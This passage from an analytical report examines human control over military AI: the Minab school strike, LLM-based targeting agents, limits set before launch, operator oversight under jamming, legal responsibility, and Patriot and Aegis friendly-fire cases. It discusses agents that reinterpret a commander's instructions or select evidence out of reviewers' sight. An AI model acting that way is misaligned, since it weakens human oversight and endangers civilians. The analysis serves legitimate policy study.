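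The officials also blamed the rush to finalise targets, the old intelligence and cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school before the strike, and no rule required it. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under President Biden, thinks the haste is harder to excuse because the United States chose when to start the war and was not responding to an attack.

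No published investigation has attributed the strike to AI. The leaked findings describe over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Some headlines, including NDTV's, go beyond this evidence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that initial speculation about AI had been wrong. That account is closer to the leaked findings than it seems, because trusting Maven to do a check nobody had asked it to do would be a human error.

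In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. NDTV quotes its conclusion that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The people planning an attack have the duty to verify the target, so this finding doesn't depend on what Maven did.

Officials say the Pentagon's inquiry has been almost complete for months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections, although a Pentagon official said the inquiry was continuing. The report was still unpublished on 26 November. The House and Senate defence bills both contain provisions to force its release. Until it is released, outsiders can't tell how long anyone reviewed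 the site, whether the folder showed the age of the imagery, or who could have removed the school from the list.

### Software agents that choose what to look for

The Pentagon wants to automate more of the early steps. On 25 June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a project it expects to transform "battle management, decision support, and targeting". An AI agent is a program that can plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. The agents will continuously scan military systems and give commanders structured options within seconds, according to ExecutiveGov. One of the first uses is predictive targeting. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that people will have supervisory roles, and quotes Stanley's promise to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

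In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues that final approval can't fulfill such a promise. She is writing about agents built around large language models, which can follow instructions in ordinary language. She doesn't claim that any particular fielded system works this way, and says there is no public evidence that Anduril's command system, Lattice, does.

In one of her examples, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which one. Without needing to be programmed to look for blue, the agent finds that three cameras have picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and works out a probable answer. It can also send a drone to collect more evidence, break the task into smaller ones, and use its memory of earlier missions to choose which sensors to rely on.

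The ability to interpret instructions and draw on memory makes AI agents useful, but it also transfers choices from people to software. An officer might tell an agent to consult her before it treats a civilian vehicle as hostile. In an older program, engineers would have fixed the conditions for consulting her. With a language model, the agent's interpretation of her instruction determines which vehicles count as civilian and whether she is consulted. Its memory may also lead it to treat two apparently identical trucks differently, and the officer may be unable to tell whether it used information she lacked or made a mistake.

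Davidovic proposes a minimum standard that human judgment must form a substantial part of the explanation of why a particular target was hit. A commander's signature at the end doesn't meet this standard if an agent selected all the evidence. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld a video that proved his alibi. The officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

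She thinks the judgment people exercise when they design and test the agent is too remote if the agent later changes its plans and priorities. She also doubts that a supervisor could follow so many decisions without another AI system, which would itself need supervision. She doesn't think a ban is realistic. She recommends better testing, limits that a language model can't reinterpret, and more safeguards that don't depend on human approval. She thinks nominal approval is just for show and distracts from those measures.

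The argument is stronger about responsibility than about safety. Unlike a human staff, an agent can't be held responsible for what it left out, so some of the causes of a bad strike would no longer trace back to a person. But agents could make civilians safer if they made fewer mistakes than analysts. The leaked account of Minab supports Davidovic's claim that errors begin long before approval, but it also shows that having people at the earlier steps is not enough to prevent them. An analyst noticed the school, but the warning didn't reach the people who chose the targets.

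### Giving the software the commander's intent

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University agree that final approval comes too late. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that software may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets by the time it prompts a person to approve a strike. Requiring approval for every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose building the commander's intent into the software from the start.

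Their model separates slow-changing behaviour, such as pursuing the mission's main aim, from fast reactions to new information. They write the agent's range of behaviour as A(f), where f is how quickly the behaviour changes. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of A(f) to give the system's actual behaviour, S(f). For example, a commander might give full weight to protecting a convoy but little weight to sudden changes of target near a town. An agent that spotted a suspicious lorry there would then stay with the convoy. She might let it react more freely in open desert.

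The article doesn't explain how to measure the "frequency" of a decision or turn a legal judgment into a weight, so for now the mathematics is mostly an analogy. The underlying idea is more practical, and resembles the limits a warship's captain sets before letting the guns fire automatically. But such limits depend on the data. An instruction to avoid schools would not have protected the one in Minab, because the database listed it as a military facility. A rule against nominating any building without an image from the past six months might have protected it, if the reports of seven-year-old imagery are right.

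Approval at the end would still help catch cases the commander didn't anticipate. In a related article for the Institute for National Strategic Studies, Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, and they include some mandatory human involvement in the loop. A sensible combination would apply the commander's rules from the first step and show reviewers which rules affected each nomination.

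### Whether software could reduce civilian harm

Software can also give a commander more choices. For the warehouse, a planning tool could compare three bombs at four times of day and show that a smaller bomb at noon, when the neighbours are at work, would destroy the ammunition without endangering anyone next door. A hurried planner might consider only two of those twelve combinations. But the tool would have to search for less harmful options, and Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

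People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Lewis says that in his experience civilian deaths often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies current practice could repeat such errors faster, but a program built to look for contradictions might catch some of them.

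Several targeting experts hope for automatic checks that use public sources such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to review, according to a report on the April 2026 targeting doctrine carried by NDTV. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that after Minab, Palantir added tools to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies reviewers may have missed. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and blames a deeply flawed target-selection process.

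Minab somewhat supports this view, because commercial images showing the playground had existed for years. But a checking tool also creates work. If it flagged 600 of 2,000 nominations, four reviewers working only on these warnings would have four minutes for each. They might start dismissing warnings if most turned out to be false.

Better accuracy can also coincide with more deaths if the number of strikes rises. In a hypothetical campaign, staff choose 100 targets and get 4 per cent wrong, causing four mistaken strikes. With better software, they get only 2 per cent wrong but strike 300 targets, so mistaken strikes rise to six. A military that reported only the error rate would appear to have made civilians safer.

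No public study seems to compare civilian harm from similar strikes planned with and without AI. A force could begin with a safer experiment, giving review teams old target folders that include known mistakes and lawful targets, and letting half the teams use a checking tool. The results would show how many more mistakes teams caught with the tool, how many lawful targets teams wrongly rejected, and how much time each correct decision took.

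## How people control an autonomous weapon before and after launch

People have to exercise much of their control over an autonomous weapon before launch. An officer who doubts an entry on a target list can often leave it until the next day, but a commander may have no chance to reconsider after launching an autonomous weapon, because it then finds its target on its own, sometimes within seconds and sometimes out of radio contact. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises a three-part series in the journal International Law Studies, divides control among developers, commanders and operators, and describes operators as having, in some ways, the least control.

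### Limits set before launch

Developers choose the training data, the machine-learning method and what the operator's screen shows. If they train a tank detector almost entirely on pictures taken in summer, it may mistake snowploughs for tanks in winter, and a commander can't correct that in the field. Testers could find the fault by trying the weapon in snow, but Just Security notes that no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. A commander therefore needs someone to tell her what the tests found and what they didn't cover. She doesn't need to know how to write code, just as she doesn't need to know the physics of a bomb.

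A weapon's hardware also limits what it can do, even if its software fails. Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, notes that a weapon carrying a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.

Within those limits, the commander chooses where, when and against what to use the weapon. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration. It reliably distinguishes tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are probably indoors but tanks may still be moving. She can also set the software to attack only when its confidence passes a threshold or when several sensors agree. Agreement between sensors helps less if the same thing fools all of them.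 A bulldozer, for example, is both loud and heavy, so it could be mistaken for a tank by both sound and ground vibration.

A larger area can raise the chance of a mistaken attack even if the weapon's error rate stays the same. Suppose the weapon mistakes 2 per cent of the bulldozers it passes for tanks. In a small area with one bulldozer, the chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent. In a larger area where it passes 25 bulldozers before it reaches a tank, the chance is about 40 per cent. A commander who knows only the error rate could badly underestimate the danger.

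The operator also has to decide when the weapon must abort its mission, for instance when its time runs out, a sensor fails or it leaves its area, and what it should do then. Self-destructing may be safe over a forest but not over a village. A timer keeps running under jamming, but a weapon can stay within a boundary only if it can determine its position accurately. If the enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, the weapon may cross the boundary while its software still calculates that it is inside.

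### Guiding, observing and terminating

The International Law Studies series describes three human tasks after launch. Operators guide the weapon by authorising updates or adjustments that keep it within the commander's intent and the law, observe its behaviour in real time, and terminate engagements that risk breaking the law or the mission's limits. These tasks place different demands on the equipment.

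| Task | Radio link | Display | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Carries commands to the weapon and confirms that it received them | The weapon's position, its current limits and the effect of a change | Time to consider the change and, if necessary, ask the commander |
| Observing | Carries pictures or sensor data back without long gaps | What the weapon has identified, how uncertain the match is and which sensors have failed | Data recent enough to act on, and shifts short enough to stay alert |
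| Terminating | Carries one short command at once | A clear warning before an attack and an abort control within reach | Enough time for the weapon to turn away after the command arrives |

When a link becomes too weak for video, it may still carry an abort command. The operator could then stop the weapon but would have little basis for deciding whether to do so.

An operator may not have time to abort an attack even when the link works. For example, suppose a munition takes 12 seconds to dive. The video reaches the operator two seconds late, she needs five seconds to recognise a bus and two to press the abort button, and the command takes another second to arrive. That leaves the munition two seconds to swerve. If the video is five seconds late, the command arrives one second after impact. An inspector who checked only for an abort button would miss this difference.

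Five seconds is also optimistic for an operator who has watched an uneventful screen all night. Just Security lists fatigue, overload and automation bias among the operator's difficulties, and warns that a display that hides uncertainty or limits the override can make her intervention symbolic. It recommends being realistic about the operator's role and addressing such weaknesses earlier, during design and planning.

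### When approval is too slow

Navies accepted decades ago that a person can't always approve each shot. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980. More than twenty other states have since adopted it. The Phalanx searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement.

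A ship's officer may have time to approve fire against one incoming missile but not against several arriving together, which is how a competent enemy would attack. For example, a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so if the ship's radar picks it up late, at 3,000 metres, it will hit in ten seconds. Suppose the gun needs five of those seconds to destroy it, and the officer needs three to confirm each target. She can approve fire against a single missile in time. If three arrive together, she approves the third after nine seconds, which leaves the gun only one second to destroy it.

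Ukraine has a similar problem with Russian attack drones. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to detect and destroy them in the air without a person approving each interception, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand. It doesn't compare casualties under the two arrangements, but the numbers support its argument when dozens of drones arrive at once.

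The case for supervised autonomy is good against drones and missiles but weaker where friendly or civilian aircraft share the sky. A system that fires too quickly for a person to approve each shot also leaves little time to catch its mistakes. In 2003, for example, American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft.

People reviewing the ground targets found by Ukraine's software don't face the same deadline. The Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera feeds, or about one every 50 seconds, and people validate them before anyone fires. A headquarters that can't keep up could add reviewers or leave some targets alone, since few of the targets will destroy it within ten seconds. The Cipher Brief therefore proposes reserving human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions.

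### When jamming cuts the link

Most of Ukraine's systems still have an operator in or on the loop, and The Cipher Brief describes full autonomy as rare. Forces mainly use autonomy to steer a drone over the last stretch to its target, to navigate through jamming and to avoid collisions. A jammer floods the drone's radio frequency with noise, so the drone cannot pick out its operator's commands, and the operator may lose the video. A drone that depends on constant steering is then likely to miss or crash.

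With terminal guidance, the operator marks a target while she can still see it, and the software follows that object after the link fails. Suppose she marks an army lorry from 800 metres, the drone flies at 20 metres a second, and the link fails immediately. The drone then flies without her for 40 seconds. She chose the specific lorry, so under the American directive the drone is probably semi-autonomous. But if the driver stops beside an ambulance after 20 seconds, she can't see that or call off the attack. Her control consists of the choice she made at 800 metres and any abort rules that she or the designers had set.

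If the link fails before the operator has marked a target, the drone could return, land, circle while it tries to reconnect, or search for a target by itself. Only the last option makes it an autonomous weapon. The people who write the rule for a lost link therefore decide, possibly months before the flight, whether enemy jamming turns a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one.

Ukraine wants more autonomy because of jamming, but also because drone operators have become targets. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and many frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to move drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually by making drones fully autonomous. Working from farther away protects the operators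 but makes them more dependent on the link to the drone.

Cost also affects how much control forces can build into a weapon. A one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400, according to The Cipher Brief, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of them. If a second sensor or a jam-resistant radio cost $200, adding it would raise the price of the cheapest drone by half. Armies may therefore leave such safeguards out of the weapons they use in the greatest numbers.

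### How many vehicles one person can supervise

If one person could supervise many weapons, a force could keep people on the loop without an operator for each weapon. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one person can handle. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get the vehicle back to a state where it can be left alone again.

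Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a surveillance drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or five. The operator has time to deal with four other drones while the first flies alone, and the "plus one" counts the first.

Five drones is the most the operator can handle, because at 30 seconds each they fill the whole 150-second cycle. The formula also assumes that they need help one at a time. If three need her at once, the third waits for a minute. She may also need ten seconds to remember what each drone was doing, which raises the interaction time to 40 seconds and lowers the fan-out to four. One way to account for queues is to add the average wait to the interaction time, and a 20-second wait would lower the fan-out further, to three.

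One person can direct far more vehicles by giving orders to groups. In 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran trials in which one person directed more than 100 small aircraft and ground robots in a mock town. She chose tactics, such as surrounding a building, and the software divided the work among the robots. Researchers at Oregon State University estimated the supervisors' workload and found that it often passed their threshold for overload, though only for a few minutes at a time. The robots carried no live weapons, so the trials don't show that one person could judge 100 attacks.

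Average neglect time can be misleading for weapons. An operator who only has to adjust a circling munition's route may be able to leave it alone for two minutes. But if it might begin a 12-second dive at any moment, she can't leave it for even one minute and still expect to stop a bad attack. The same person might therefore be able to guide five munitions but reliably stop only one from attacking. A force that reports a ratio of five munitions to one operator should say which task it measured.

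### The case for limits set in advance

If approval is too slow, the link is unreliable and the operator is overstretched, a force has to rely mainly on the limits it set beforehand. Wood thinks these limits can be enough for meaningful human control. He compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat, which carries out the decision of the person who set the temperature even though she doesn't approve each adjustment of the heating. He calls such a machine a "will-extending" system, and says a weapon qualifies if its user understands it well enough to foresee its effects with reasonable accuracy and knows how to restrict them.

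Wood borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules for an attack, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. He argues that control requires a person only in the policy loop. Soldiers already use artillery, anti-tank mines and missiles that they can't recall, and few people would say that soldiers have no control over these weapons. Requiring live control over every individual attack would also rule out many defences against missiles. Wood reads the campaigners' wording as an undeclared ban, although Article 36's emphasis on area and time suggests that it meant a looser requirement.

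Wood is more worried about decision support systems than about autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a weapon into a chosen area has to think about the targets, the bystanders and the weapon's faults before launching it. An analyst who receives a finished recommendation may defer to it, which Wood calls "will-offloading". But this contrast depends on how people behave, and a busy commander could accept default limits with as little thought as an analyst who clicks "approve".

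*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from military practice. Under mission command, which many Western armies say they follow, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets constraints, and leaves them to work out how. The paper proposes extending this to machines and replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". One of its arguments is that a weapon that needs a continuous link is vulnerable to jamming. The term "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier paper by Devitt, who compared a commander's advance instructions to the directives patients write about their future medical care.

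A fictional evacuation shows how the arrangement might work. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter for a badly wounded soldier, so the commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. She chooses one of three routes that the software offers and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle must notify her and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. Its message to her fails to get through, so the vehicle takes the detour, and she approves it once contact returns.

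The detour seems right because the purpose of the mission was to save the soldier, but the same behaviour would be dangerous in a weapon. A munition that finds no targets in its area could extend its search by 7 per cent while out of contact, to serve the commander's general aim, and reach a village she had deliberately excluded. Setting limits in advance gives people control only if some of those limits stay fixed while the weapon is out of contact.

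The comparison with human subordinates also has limits. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, and refer instead to a commander's confidence in a machine's performance. They also say that researchers haven't yet defined or measured a machine's "understanding" of an order. A lieutenant who reaches the village can recognise that the order no longer fits and refuse to fire, but the software can do so only as far as its designers and training have prepared it for the situation.

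### What nobody foresaw

The main objection to relying on advance limits is that a commander can exclude a village but can't list everything that might enter the remaining area in the next 40 minutes. The philosopher Leveringhaus thinks some of the usual ethical arguments fail to show a moral difference between autonomous weapons and older ones, but still considers autonomous weapons problematic at present because they are unpredictable.

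Wood concedes that outcomes remain partly unpredictable, but argues that this is true of every weapon. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade, even though he doesn't know where each fragment will go or whether a civilian is hiding inside. Wood also says that some systems shouldn't be used at all, and suggests that these probably include weapons that keep learning in the field.

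Comparing an autonomous weapon to a grenade is fair when a stray fragment hits someone by chance, but it works poorly when the weapon attacks the wrong target. The soldier throwing the grenade chose the building, and his information about it is only a few seconds old. An autonomous weapon that searches for 40 minutes may attack something that wasn't in the area when anyone last looked. The comparison holds better for short flights over a small area that somebody has just checked.

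Sari divides the planners' legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is legally a target, and establishing which particular object the weapon will strike. When a weapon is launched to search for any tank in a valley, nobody has yet established which tank it will strike. Sari therefore concludes that the commander can't fully meet the duty when she activates the weapon, whereas he reads the ICRC as saying that she must.

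If he is right, part of the verification has to happen after launch. An operator with a working link to the weapon could do it. Without a link, the weapon's software would have to do it, or nobody would. The commander also can't properly weigh the civilian harm from an attack on a tank before anyone knows which tank it will be or who is standing nearby.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article, argues that the principle of distinction restricts when, where and how forces may use autonomous weapons but can't support a blanket ban. The ICRC (2026) observes that forces now use them mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. Limits set before launch are most convincing in these settings, because few unexpected events could make the target unlawful. The ICRC also reports that these constraints are loosening.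 As forces use the weapons closer to towns and in areas where civilian and military traffic mix, the commander's forecast becomes less reliable, even if the weapon doesn't change.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

If a munition kills the passengers of a civilian bus, the state that launched it is the first to be held responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. Customary law has a similar rule for states outside the treaty. The victims' government doesn't have to prove that any individual meant to hit the bus, but it must show that the attack broke the law. An honest mistake made after all feasible precautions may not have broken it.

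A criminal court has to look at what each person knew and intended. An operator who recognised the bus, had time to abort and deliberately let the dive continue could be guilty of a war crime. If jamming had cut her link, she could not have chosen whether to abort. A commander who intentionally sent the munition to a road full of buses would be responsible for that decision, just as if she had ordered an artillery strike.

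Command responsibility covers a superior's failure to deal with crimes by her subordinates. The Cove refers Australian officers to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I as its basis. In outline, a prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over her subordinates, that she knew of their crimes or had information from which she should have known, and that she failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. If an operator repeatedly moves search areas over markets and the commander ignores the reports, she may be liable even though she did not launch any weapons herself.

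The doctrine of command responsibility applies poorly to a malfunction, because a munition can't commit a crime. If its software mistakes a bus for a howitzer and no person acted criminally, the commander didn't fail to prevent a subordinate's crime. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) instead uses the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. One could then ask whether the commander had enough information about the weapon, and enough power over its use, to prevent the harm.

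Whether this leaves a responsibility gap is disputed. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that it does, because commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers each help build or use the weapon, but none of them understands or controls it well enough to be legally culpable. GIGA also argues that earlier legal reviews become meaningless if a system keeps learning after deployment. A force can avoid this second problem by freezing the weapon's software before launch.

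Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions leads to every launch, so a chain of responsibility always exists. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI is the latest in a long line of technologies, including artillery and strategic bombing, that have distanced those who use force from its consequences. It holds that AI speeds up this trend but does not fundamentally change the moral structure that governs it. Similarly, the American position at the UN is that people must keep full responsibility for lethal decisions.

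These replies show that investigators can find people who made decisions, but not that a court could convict any of them. Suppose the developers used too few pictures of buses, the testers skipped bad weather, the commander didn't read the test report, and the operator was watching 12 munitions. Together these faults caused the passengers' deaths. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness, and each person may have been merely careless. That leaves a gap in criminal liability, even though the state may owe compensation and several people deserve blame.

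Similar gaps exist without autonomy, and Minab may prove to be one. Autonomous weapons could widen them by spreading decisions over more people and more years. Militaries can discipline people for carelessness that falls short of a war crime, but investigators need to know who was careless. The Cipher Brief recommends that forces document human intent in the system's design, so that accountability doesn't depend only on an operator's last-minute approval. A force could also require a named officer to accept in writing the weapon's known error rates and untested conditions before each type of mission. If the testers never tried the weapon in fog, an inquiry could then establish whether they told the commander who launched it in fog.

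## What operators need to know, and how they are trained

A commander who formally accepts a weapon's known error rates has to understand what they mean for the mission she is planning. An analyst reading a confidence score and a drone operator switching on an autonomous mode need a similar understanding. Armed forces rely on training to provide it, and Directive 3000.09 requires the American services to certify that training for their weapons. Some of the best-documented failures come from Iraq in 2003, when crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while largely doing what the Army had trained them to do.

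### Knowing the machine without knowing the code

An operator first needs to know what the developers trained and tested the system on. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a set of recommended practices published in January 2026 by the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies, warns users not to assume that a system trained mainly on data from one region will work in another. Combat data is also scarce, according to *AI for Military Decision Making* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A staff officer reading a program's prediction of an enemy's next move should know that it may be based on data from very few real battles.

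An operator also needs to know how the system fails, which she can learn without reading its code. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes an operator who flies an explosive drone at armoured carriers. The drone's terminal guidance can take over if jamming cuts her link, but it can't tell friend from foe because both armies use similar vehicles, so she has to keep it off while she flies over her own troops. Dust may also confuse it. The agency wants operators to know what the drone does if it loses its target, such as looking for the same vehicle or picking another one.

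CSET warns that language models can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it. An officer therefore can't judge a model's answer by how well argued it sounds, and has to read the reports it cites.

A confidence score or an accuracy figure applies only in conditions like those of the test. Suppose testers show a tank detector 100 tanks and 100 tractors. It flags 90 of the tanks and 10 of the tractors, so 90 per cent of its alerts are right. In a farming valley with 10 tanks and 200 tractors, the same detector, with the same error rates, would flag 9 tanks and 20 tractors, and only 31 per cent of its alerts would be right. An operator who trusted the 90 per cent figure and acted on every alert would attack more than two tractors for every tank.

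An enemy who knows the detector can make it less reliable by using decoys, or by jamming or hacking the system. The AutoPractices toolkit lists recognising such attacks among the things to teach operators. Sensors also cannot detect some facts, such as who is under a roof, so operators need to know when to ask a scout or check another source.

Knowing a system's flaws can only partly make up for them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack are design problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. This is true for an operator whose only sensor is the faulty one, but a commander who knows that dust confuses her drones can at least wait for clearer air before using them.

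### The Tornado

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In its automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado aircraft were returning to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer an electronic challenge. They received no answer, so they fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

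The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado's crew didn't know that its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery and had no access to the wider air picture. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

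The crew therefore knew that the symbol on their screen meant a missile, that it had not answered an IFF query, and that their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They also needed to know that a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF can look like an anti-radiation missile when it comes in to land.

The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats and had covered too little about threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

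Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of how Patriot operators had performed. The British figure seems more reliable because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides. The difference matters because a trained crew could use a minute to call the neighbouring battery, but could do very little with ten seconds.

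### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile, and the missile hit a Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004).

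*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's account differs slightly. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft, since the track they fired at was false. He also says the tactical director either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado incident depended on everyone remembering that setting.

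An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and blamed hindsight.

### What the reviews said about training

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But the board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor fit for this war, in which the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

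Patriot engaged only 11 targets, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. Those two errors look rare when measured against 41,000 sorties, at a rate of about one in 20,000. A crew that had practised mainly against simulated missiles would have learned that an alarm nearly always means a missile.

Hawley reports that the Army's own board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment" and called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training never covered this. Hawley borrows the term "experiosclerosis" for crews' resulting belief that they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines.

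Hawley had warned the Army against automatic mode in 1992, so he has a personal stake in this account. But the British inquiry and the two American boards also found fault with the training. None of them treated training as the only cause. The Tornado's IFF was not working and the battery's radios had not arrived, and better training would not have fixed either problem.

### The Navy and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles, has much the same capabilities as Patriot, including firing without human input, but the Navy has organised its people differently. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes several qualified sailors working to identify each radar track, which they can do manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. By contrast, the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default.

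A Navy training manual from 1991 warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be broken, and told them to have as many aircraft as possible check a contact that did not reply. The Patriot crew lacked this knowledge. But the manual also said that if time was short, sailors had to assume the contact was an enemy. A crew following that advice might also have shot down the Tornado.

The Navy's approach has also had disasters. When the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, according to CSET, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, misread the system and reported that the aircraft was descending. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had trusted a system that was wrong.

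In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the link had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's watch team believed both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. A lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed that the supposed enemy missile was showing as friendly, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing.

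Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists too little training together and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors didn't challenge the decision strongly enough. The *Gettysburg* had spent nearly 60 per cent of its time at sea apart from the carrier. One official complained that their joint exercise lasted only two days, too short to repeat anything that went wrong.

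These cases show that training a crew to be sceptical of one machine doesn't protect it from trusting another. The *Gettysburg*'s team could identify tracks by hand, but relied on a broken data link that they believed was working. The cases don't show whether the Army or the Navy has the safer method, because the two systems face different threats and nobody has published comparable rates of wrong shots.

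### Calibrated trust

Researchers call the aim of such training calibrated trust, which the European Defence Agency defines as trust that corresponds to the system's actual trustworthiness. In practice, reliance is what counts. An operator should follow the machine where it is more reliable than her alternatives and check or overrule it where it is less reliable.

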